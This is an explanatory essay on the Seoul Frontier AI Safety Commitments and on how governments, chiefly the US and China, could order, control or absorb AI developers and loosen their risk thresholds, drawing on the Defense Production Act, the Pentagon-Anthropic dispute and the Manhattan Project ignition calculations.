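# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and a government's power to command an AI developer

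## What the companies promised, and what it means to be under government command

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by developers of advanced AI about how they will handle the most severe risks from their models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. The signatories promised to decide in advance how much risk is too much, to publish a "safety framework" explaining how they would stay under that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so.

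Those promises are based on the assumption that the developer makes the decisions. A government can change that by ordering a private company to do something, buying control of the company, or absorbing it into a department. In any of these positions, a developer may have to break its promises. How serious the conflict is depends a good deal on the exact wording of the promise.

### The signatories

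Sixteen organisations first agreed to the commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more joined in February 2025, just before a follow-up summit in Paris (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. As of June 2026, the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later changes.

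| Headquarters | Agreed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The Commitments define a signatory's "home government" as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For more than half of the signatories, that is the US government.

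There are no penalties for breaking the Commitments, and no body is assigned to judge whether a signatory has kept them. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary pledge.

### The eight paragraphs

The full text, preserved in an archive of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an opening passage and eight numbered paragraphs. The companies promise in the opening passage to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The numbered paragraphs contain the following, in plain words.

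- Paragraph I: Signatories assess the risks of their models across the models' whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider test results from outsiders, such as independent evaluators and home governments, again "as appropriate".
- Paragraph II: They set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and check how close a model is to crossing one. Trusted actors should have a say in defining thresholds, including home governments "as appropriate".
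- Paragraph III: They explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
- Paragraph IV: They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They go on developing and deploying it only if "they assess" that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
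- Paragraph V: They keep investing in their ability to do all of the above, and take account of emerging best practice and international standards.
- Paragraph VI: They adhere to paragraphs I to V, which includes assigning people and money to the task and keeping their internal accountability under review.
- Paragraph VII: They are open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details they hold back with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate".
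- Paragraph VIII: They explain how, "if at all", external actors such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks, their framework and their adherence to it.

Some of these qualifiers weaken the commitments much more than others. "If at all" reduces paragraph VIII to a duty to describe outside involvement, so a developer that involves no outsiders keeps the promise by saying so. "As appropriate" doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, and since the Commitments set up no body to judge this, each signatory decides in practice. Similarly, "they assess" in paragraph IV lets the signatory judge whether the residual risk is low enough without any outsider's agreement.

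"In the extreme" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the promise to stop applies only in some unspecified class of dire cases. More probably, it just introduces the case described in the rest of the sentence, where no available safeguard will bring the risk below the threshold. On that reading, the phrase doesn't limit the promise to stop, and that promise is the firmest in the document.

The opening passage also gives signatories room to change their commitments. Because the science is still developing, their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly announce the change and give their reasons. A signatory that comes to think its thresholds were too strict can therefore loosen them openly without breaking its word. But the stated ground for such changes is scientific progress. An instruction from a ministry is a different kind of reason,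 and the developer might not be allowed to disclose it.

The Commitments are also limited to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They don't cover a narrow system, such as one that steers a missile, however dangerous it is, and they don't cover general-purpose models that have fallen well behind the most advanced ones.

### Where governments appear in the text

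Four of the eight paragraphs mention governments. They may test models (paragraph I), advise on thresholds (II), receive information that the public does not get (VII) and take part in assessing risks (VIII). The commitments never describe a government commanding or owning a signatory. Paragraph VIII lists governments among the "external actors", alongside academics and civil society.

The drafters wrote the pledge for "organisations", not only private firms, and one of the original sixteen, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government. Still, the text makes sense only if the developer is somewhat separate from its home government, because it is hard to take advice from, or share information with, a body you are already part of.

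Officials sometimes made their own role in the pledge sound firmer than it was. The UK government announced in a second summit press release that developers "will take input from governments and AI Safety Institutes" on thresholds, leaving out the "as appropriate" in paragraph II. Even under that wording, governments are only advisers.

Governments promised less at Seoul than the companies did. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the documents they signed. In the main declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union only "note" the Commitments. A day later, ministers from twenty-seven countries and a representative of the EU recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. A model that a state keeps for its own use and never sells or releases does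 not obviously fit that description. China, the home government of three of the Commitments' signatories, joined neither statement, and no government promised in either one to leave developers free to keep their commitments.

A later American pledge came closer to having a government as a party. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, agreed to a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump told reporters, "I signed it as president," according to The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026). In early December, the companies agreed with administration officials to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board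 committee by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The reported terms set out what the companies should do but do not limit what a president may order them to do, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism.

### Orders, secrets and three kinds of developer

A chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass in an army or a government. A minister instructs the head of an agency, who instructs a division chief, who instructs an engineer, and each has a duty to obey lawful orders from the level above. An order is lawful if the person giving it has the authority to do so and carrying it out would not break the law. A health minister cannot give lawful orders to a defence ministry weapons laboratory. A general can give lawful orders to a soldier, but an order to shoot prisoners would be unlawful.

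Because a voluntary pledge is not law, an order to break one can be lawful. The promise made in Seoul gives a subordinate a reason to object to such an order, but not a legal excuse for disobeying it.

Classification is the official marking of information as secret. It makes unauthorised disclosure punishable and limits access to people with official permission, called a clearance. Officials can classify test results, a description of a model, or an order to a developer. If the order is classified, the developer may be unable to tell the public that its behaviour has changed, or why.

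How far all this reaches into an AI developer depends on what kind of body the developer is.

A private company that receives a compulsory order, meaning an instruction it must carry out by law, is still outside the government's chain of command. Its chief executive has no superior in government, so officials need a specific legal power that covers what they want, and these powers differ between countries. The company keeps its owners and directors and remains a signatory to the Commitments. It can challenge the order in court, comply under protest, or refuse and accept the punishment.

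In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, a new model, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as the first real test of who decides when a model is safe to release, and notes that the government gave no evidence or specifics. Anthropic had judged the model ready, but the government wanted it held back. A company can obey an order of that kind without breaking paragraph IV, because the Commitments don't require anyone to release a model. A conflict could arise if the government ordered a company to release a model that the company wanted to hold back.

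When the state holds a controlling stake in a company, the government acts as an owner. It votes its shares, appoints directors, and replaces them if it is dissatisfied. The company is still a separate legal body with its own obligations, and its directors usually owe duties to the company as a whole, which gives them some basis for refusing a minister's instructions.

The ideas that have circulated in Washington so far stop well short of government control. In June, Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that Trump was open to the government becoming a part-owner of AI companies. A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five percent stake, which is too small to elect a board.

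Shareholdings are only a rough guide to control. The Cairo Review describes how the Chinese government can steer private AI firms without owning them, through Communist Party channels, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A Chinese signatory with no state shareholder may be less able to refuse government demands than an American signatory in which the US Treasury owns shares.

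Finally, a developer can become part of a government agency. Its board disappears, its staff become public employees, and its head reports to an official who reports to a minister. The government then needs no special legal power to direct the developer, because the chain of command extends to its engineers. No leading American developer is in this position. The Cairo Review regards outright seizure in the United States as an option for a crisis, and expects government control to tighten gradually instead, from reporting duties to conditions on release to secret projects inside companies that remain private.

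If that forecast is right, real cases will often combine private and government control. A private company with a classified project for a defence ministry, in a secure building with cleared staff, already works partly under an agency's rules. Government control is therefore best assessed for each decision, by asking who could overrule the developer and by what means.

### A model above its threshold

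Suppose a developer called Calder signed the Commitments and published a safety framework. One of its thresholds is that a model must not enable a person without expert training to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Real frameworks contain similar thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes one from the AI research organisation Magic in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

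Halfway through training, Calder's newest model crosses the threshold. Calder trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers, screens its users and locks down its weights. It tests again, and the residual risk is still too high. There are no safeguards left to try. Calder's framework, following paragraph IV, requires training to stop. (Not every framework would: as of December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve that companies had published.)

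Then a government superior orders training to continue because a rival state is thought to be close behind. If Calder is a private company, the superior is an official with the legal power to compel it. If the state controls its shares, the superior is a chair newly appointed by the government, and if Calder is part of an agency, the superior is its boss. In each version the order is lawful, and nobody disputes the test results. The superior accepts that the risk is above the threshold but still wants the model.

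Most obviously, Calder cannot obey both the order and paragraph IV, because training would break its promise and stopping would disobey the order. The order will normally take legal priority, since no court enforces a voluntary pledge, but if Calder trains, it still knowingly breaks its promise.

A cleverer superior could avoid the clash by ordering Calder to raise the threshold until the model falls below it, and then to carry on. Calder would have an assessment showing that the model is below the threshold, so it could claim to have kept paragraph IV to the letter. This is a hollowing out, in which a commitment loses its purpose while its wording is still followed. Paragraph VIII is even easier to hollow out, because it includes the words "if at all". A hollowing out may well be worse for the public than a contradiction, because there is no visible breach to object to.

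The remaining possibility is that the promise lapses because the company that made it no longer exists. If the government dissolves Calder and moves its engineers and model into a defence agency, the agency breaks no pledge by continuing the training, because it never made one. A state-controlled Calder is harder to classify. It is still the same legal body, so its promise presumably stands, though a new board could quickly withdraw it.

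A company's promise can lapse without government action. SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's December list of companies in the White House accord has SpaceX in the place xAI held in September. The Seoul list still included xAI, at least as of June. SpaceX may consider itself bound by xAI's promise, but the Commitments contain no clause about successors, so the text does not settle whether it is.

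## What a government can order a developer to do

A US official who wanted to order Calder to keep training would need legal authority, and would probably cite the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Its wording is broad, but Congress had steel mills and tank factories in mind, and courts have not settled how much of an AI developer's work it covers.

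### How the Defense Production Act works

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. Officials mostly use it to attach a priority rating to a government order, which requires the company to fill that order before any other customer's. The government does this regularly in defence procurement, including for software and IT services (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

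The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of these priority contracts by anyone he finds capable of carrying them out, so a company cannot simply decline the order. Even a developer that has never sold to the military can be required to do so. The statute excludes employment contracts, however, so the president can use it to bind Calder but not to keep a particular engineer there.

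Title I also allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used it since. "Upon such conditions" could therefore be read broadly or narrowly, and there is hardly any case law on it.

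The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further limit on the president, who must find that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute, at 50 U.S.C. 4511(b), requires those findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. An order to one developer about one model would probably not need them.

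Under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. These exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can override them.

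Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I without such a ground commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, under 50 U.S.C. 4513. The fine is small for a large AI company, but the risk of prison might matter more to its executives. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that still refused would be in contempt.

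A company that obeys, by contrast, gets legal protection. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, wanted the government to reimburse them for their settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court refused because the section gives a company a defence against lawsuits but no right to reimbursement.

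The liability shield would clearly help Calder if its civilian customers sued over delayed service. Its protection is less clear if Calder finished a dangerous model under orders, someone used the model to make a pathogen, and the victims sued. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad, but the victims would argue that Calder's own carelessness, not the order, caused the harm. Even so, the Act makes obeying much safer than refusing, and a company's lawyers would have trouble advising its directors to risk prosecution to keep a voluntary pledge.

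President Biden used Title VII of the Act, which includes a power to gather information, in an executive order that made AI developers report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order has since been rescinded. Rozenshtein observes that this use of Title VII makes it harder for a developer to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all. Title I goes much further than requiring reports to a home government, which the Commitments already allow for.

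### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December in section 2004 of a stopgap funding bill, H.R. 6500 (Congressional Record, available on GovInfo), which President Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Act is therefore still in force in early December. Trump invoked it in October to increase the supply of oil (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

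The government's temporary funding runs out on the same day. Congress has until then to pass full-year budgets or another stopgap, according to a Breaking Defense report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Since the last extension of the Act was part of a stopgap, the next one may be too. But the Act has lapsed at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

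A president could not issue new orders under Title I during a lapse. The liability shield would remain in force because the expiry clause, reproduced in GovInfo's *Termination of chapter*, exempts it.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but let the president invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of mid-August. The change would make it harder to threaten a developer with Title I in an ordinary contract dispute, but it would do less to restrain a determined president, because the president declares national emergencies.

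### Three demands on a developer

Suppose the Pentagon wants the current model that Calder already sells to businesses, on Calder's usual terms. The government is only asking to get an existing product ahead of other customers, and Rozenshtein regards its power to do so as well established. Nothing in the Commitments prevents this either, assuming Calder followed its framework when it released the model.

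The case is harder if the model exists but Calder has kept it in-house because the residual risk is above a threshold. Calder could rely on the exceptions for items it does not supply and items it makes only for its own use. These exceptions fit the models that paragraph IV is meant to hold back, although the Commerce Department did not write them to protect safety decisions. They offer little protection, because the department can override them and the government could argue that it may allocate anything that exists, sold or unsold. Calder would also have a weaker case if it had already sold early access to a few partners.

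Suppose the government wants the model Calder sells, but without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. Rozenshtein sets out how each side would argue. The government would say that the product is the same, since the weights and capabilities are unchanged and only the contract terms differ. It could add that usage terms are exactly the kind of "conditions" a president may set when allocating a service. The developer would reply that its limits are part of the service and that, because no customer can buy the model without them, the government is demanding something the company does not supply.

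Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the allocation power is so broad. But Section 4557 gives the developer some further support, because it forbids companies to give rated orders worse terms than comparable orders. This suggests that Congress was worried about suppliers treating the government worse than other customers, which a developer does not do if it holds every customer to the same limits.

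Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, are closer to contract terms than to training. A developer can switch them off without changing the model's weights. This should concern anyone relying on paragraph III, since the government could describe the unfiltered model as the same product under different terms, even if the residual risk was below the threshold only because of the filters.

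The third demand is that the developer change the model itself, for example by retraining it so that it no longer refuses certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have maintained that they can force a company to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. Baker answers that if Congress had meant to allow this, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording, supports that answer. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining fairly well.

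The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that gives courts no specific power to compel production. The government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer because the Defense Production Act gives the president that power. Rozenshtein still doubts that courts would readily let the government force a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

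A developer could also argue that forced retraining violates its First Amendment right to free speech. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, forced retraining makes the company express values it rejects. Legal scholars disagree about whether training counts as speech, and several Supreme Court justices have been wary of extending such protection to algorithms.

The order to Calder, which requires it to continue a training run it has stopped, raises different issues. Calder chose to build this model and has the chips, the staff and the half-trained weights, so it would struggle to argue that it can't do the work. Its free-speech argument is also weaker, because finishing the model would not necessarily mean expressing anything Calder rejects. However, Calder does not supply half-trained models to anyone. Calder's reading of the regulation is probably the better one, but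 the government has a stronger argument under the statute, which refers to development. If the Commerce Department overrode the regulation, Calder would have to fall back on arguing that the statute does not cover such an order.

Bullock expects a developer in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. That might be soon enough for a training run that takes months. A restraining order would be of little use to a developer ordered to hand over a finished model, because the government would have the model before the court could rule.

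### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to testing these arguments in early 2026. In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered in an AI strategy memorandum that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so that suppliers could no longer forbid a use that the law allows. He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not reliably behave as their makers intend. A developer may weigh those risks very differently in its safety framework.

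Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon conflicted with the new rule. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a summary of the later appeals opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had originally agreed to such restrictions.

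On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said he would invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Hegseth instead formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This was a punishment rather than an order to supply, since Anthropic could keep its restrictions but lost the department as a customer. Before the determination, Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic's technology as a danger to the military and the other treated it as essential.

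Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding of a security risk, and Judge Henderson dissented.

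According to the law firm, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could affect even developers that don't object to military work. A developer that follows paragraph IV needs a way to restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The appeals ruling may let the Pentagon exclude the developer for having that ability.

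On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company also warned that other American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

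The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about usage limits, not Seoul thresholds. The Pentagon wanted a model Anthropic already sold, and Anthropic objected to two uses of it. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would not in itself have broken the Commitments. No court has yet considered what happens when a government orders a developer to build or release a model that is too dangerous under the developer's own framework.

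The dispute shows how much pressure officials can apply without issuing a compulsory order. When Hegseth made his threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. Baker has observed that just having a power available can give officials enough leverage to get a result. A developer that weakens its framework under such pressure cannot say that the law required it to.

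### Taking control of the company

If the government owned Calder, it would not matter whether a retrained model counted as a new product, but the government would first need a lawful way to acquire the company.

A US president probably cannot take command of an AI developer alone. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed in their jobs but ran the mills for the government, under Sawyer's directions. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Black wrote for the court that no statute authorised the seizure and that the president's role as commander in chief did not give him the power either.

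The Defense Production Act contained a power to requisition property at that time, but the government told the court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense records. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A developer resisting seizure today would surely argue that Congress once granted a power to take property under the Act and then chose not to renew it.

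If Congress authorized it, the US government could take almost any private property, including company shares, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation". Porcaro's *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) argues that the price of control might be surprisingly low. It starts with a company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Buying all the shares would cost $200 million, but buying 51% would cost only $102 million and be enough to hire and fire the board.

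Many technology companies separate voting power from economic ownership even further. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock and controls 61% of the votes. Anthropic plans a more extreme separation, according to the documents for its stock market listing. A single Class T share, controlled by a trust, carries the right to appoint most of the board. A single Class F share, owned by a company called Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the voting power. Neither share carries any claim on Anthropic's economic value. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just these two shares, and that compensation might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking.

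Porcaro is persuasive about control but less so about price. Courts usually base compensation on market value, and no market exists for either share. A judge might well decide that the right to run one of the world's leading AI companies is worth a great deal. Other shareholders would also sue, although Porcaro thinks their case could be weak because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit. He also thinks that engineers might leave and that a seizure is unlikely soon.

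The price hardly matters for the Commitments. Like the state-controlled Calder, Anthropic would still be a signatory, but its board could withdraw the promise. Compensation would go to the shareholders and not to the public, whom Anthropic made the promise to protect.

The government can also buy shares from willing sellers, which avoids the question of seizure. A Senate defence panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's stakes in private companies, along with an oversight board and regular briefings, as Williams (2026) reported in June in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

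### Chinese powers of compulsion

The Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, 01.ai and MiniMax, face a home government with broader legal powers and have fewer ways to resist it.

The most sweeping powers are in China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, but they depend on a formal decision to mobilise. Under Article 8, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, can order full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. Officials may then requisition civilian resources, and Article 55 obliges every organisation and individual to accept a lawful requisition. The state must return what it takes after use and compensate owners for direct losses.

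The law's definition of civilian resources covers facilities, equipment, premises and other supplies, which clearly includes a data centre full of chips. It is less certain to include model weights, since the drafters seem to have had physical things in mind. The law also lets the state assign military research and production to companies during a mobilisation, and the companies must organise the work and deliver on time. An order to continue developing a model fits that provision better than it fits the American Act, under which the developer can argue that it does not supply the product.

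Other duties apply in peacetime. Article 77 of the National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to security agencies, the police and relevant military bodies. Article 79 requires companies to cooperate with security measures the authorities call for. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a duty to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Anyone who obstructs that work can be detained for up to fifteen days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

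The scope of these duties is disputed. Article 7 requires support "in accordance with law", and lawyers for the telecommunications company Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law therefore did not let officials force the company to put back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether anyone can hold the security agencies to it. Clarke has the stronger argument. None of these laws specifically mentions training an AI model, but they also lack anything like the American exception for products a company does not supply.

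The difference is greatest when a company wants to object. Chinese companies can sue government bodies under the Administrative Litigation Law, but Article 13 bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in areas such as national defence. If Zhipu.ai received an ultimatum like Hegseth's and the authorities treated it as a defence matter, the company could try to negotiate privately but probably could not get a court to hear its case.

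## Who decides which risks are intolerable

A government that took over Calder could raise the threshold instead of overruling the test results. Paragraph II, which covers thresholds, leaves a good deal of room for that.

### What paragraph II asks for

Each signatory sets its own thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which may include its home government. In AGORA's copy of the text, the thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. The signatory should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk. According to a note at the end of the Commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

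The paragraph sets no limit on how high a threshold may be. One developer could tolerate a 1% chance of causing a pandemic and another only a 0.01% chance, and both could satisfy the wording. The main protection against a lax threshold is embarrassment, since outsiders can read a developer's explanation of its threshold, compare it with those of other companies, and complain.

After a takeover, the home government can do more than advise, because it can replace a board that ignores its "input". If Calder is inside an agency, the same official may both give and receive the advice. The plural "actors" suggests that Calder should consult somebody else too, but a second government department would probably count.

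The reference to international agreements might matter more after a government takeover, because treaties mainly bind states. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop biological weapons. A government that runs Calder is usually a party to the convention, while Calder as a private company is not. But the convention doesn't specify how much help an AI model may give an amateur who wants to make a pathogen.

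Ministers at Seoul agreed that their countries would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would make it harder for one government to quietly loosen its own. But the countries promised only to develop proposals, and a government that dislikes the result can stay out.

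The other elements are easier for a government to satisfy on paper. It can explain the threshold in a classified document. It can also keep the threshold checkable while letting only a few engineers with security clearances check it, because the note doesn't say who should be able to assess a breach.

A government can even raise a threshold without breaking the wording of paragraph II. Suppose Calder's new state-appointed board decides that a model may explain how to make a pandemic pathogen as long as only two hundred vetted government scientists can use it. The Commitments allow this distinction, because they let signatories define thresholds by "deployment contexts". It might even be sensible, since those scientists are less likely to start a pandemic than the general public. But vetting users does not stop a spy from stealing the weights, or the model from behaving in ways its operators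 did not intend. Calder would still have to announce the change and give its reasons, as the Commitments' opening passage requires.

### The case for letting the government decide

Perhaps the government should decide. Choosing how much pandemic risk a country should accept to stay ahead of a rival involves values as well as engineering, and nobody elected Calder's board to make that choice. The board also has a financial interest in releasing models. Voters can remove a government, and governments already decide how safe aircraft and medicines must be. A government may also have intelligence about the rival's progress that Calder lacks.

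This argument is strong when a legislature or an independent regulator sets the thresholds in public, before anyone knows which model will cross them. It is much weaker when officials set the threshold for a model they want for themselves. A privately owned Calder also has a conflict of interest, but its regulator can be independent of the company. After a government takeover, the developer and the regulator may report to the same officials.

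The US Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had both developed nuclear technology and regulated it. In 1974, Congress gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the promotion of nuclear power to a separate agency (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019, *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise*). The second agency also took over nuclear weapons, so the split did less to resolve the conflict in the weapons programme, where the government was its own customer.

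Elections are also a poor check on a single decision about a model. Voters can't punish a government for loosening a threshold if they never hear about it, and an election after a pandemic comes too late. A pandemic would also kill people in other countries, who had no vote. Nor does the argument from elections apply to every home government. The governments of China and the United Arab Emirates, which between them are home to five signatories, did not win power in competitive national elections.

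An elected government therefore has a good claim to set a limit, but a weaker claim to waive that limit when it becomes inconvenient. Past cases can partly show whether a government would hold its own programme to such a limit. The United States has faced that choice with atomic bombs and nuclear-powered spacecraft.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the project's Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another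 of the project's leaders, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

To find out whether this could happen, the physicists had to compare how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast electrons in the air lose energy as radiation. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. If the air always loses energy faster than fusion adds it, the reaction dies out. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said he had never believed in the danger.

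The best-known version of the calculation is in report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, in one version supposing that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 as the air got hotter, but reaching that temperature would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The three physicists also asked for further work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence limited.

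LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test in New Mexico, so the scientists can't have relied on it before the test, although their earlier reasoning was probably similar. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but it is unpublished.

The evidence is poor for the popular story that Compton decided the project should continue only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was less than three in a million. If he did, his limit would be an early example of the kind of threshold paragraph II describes.

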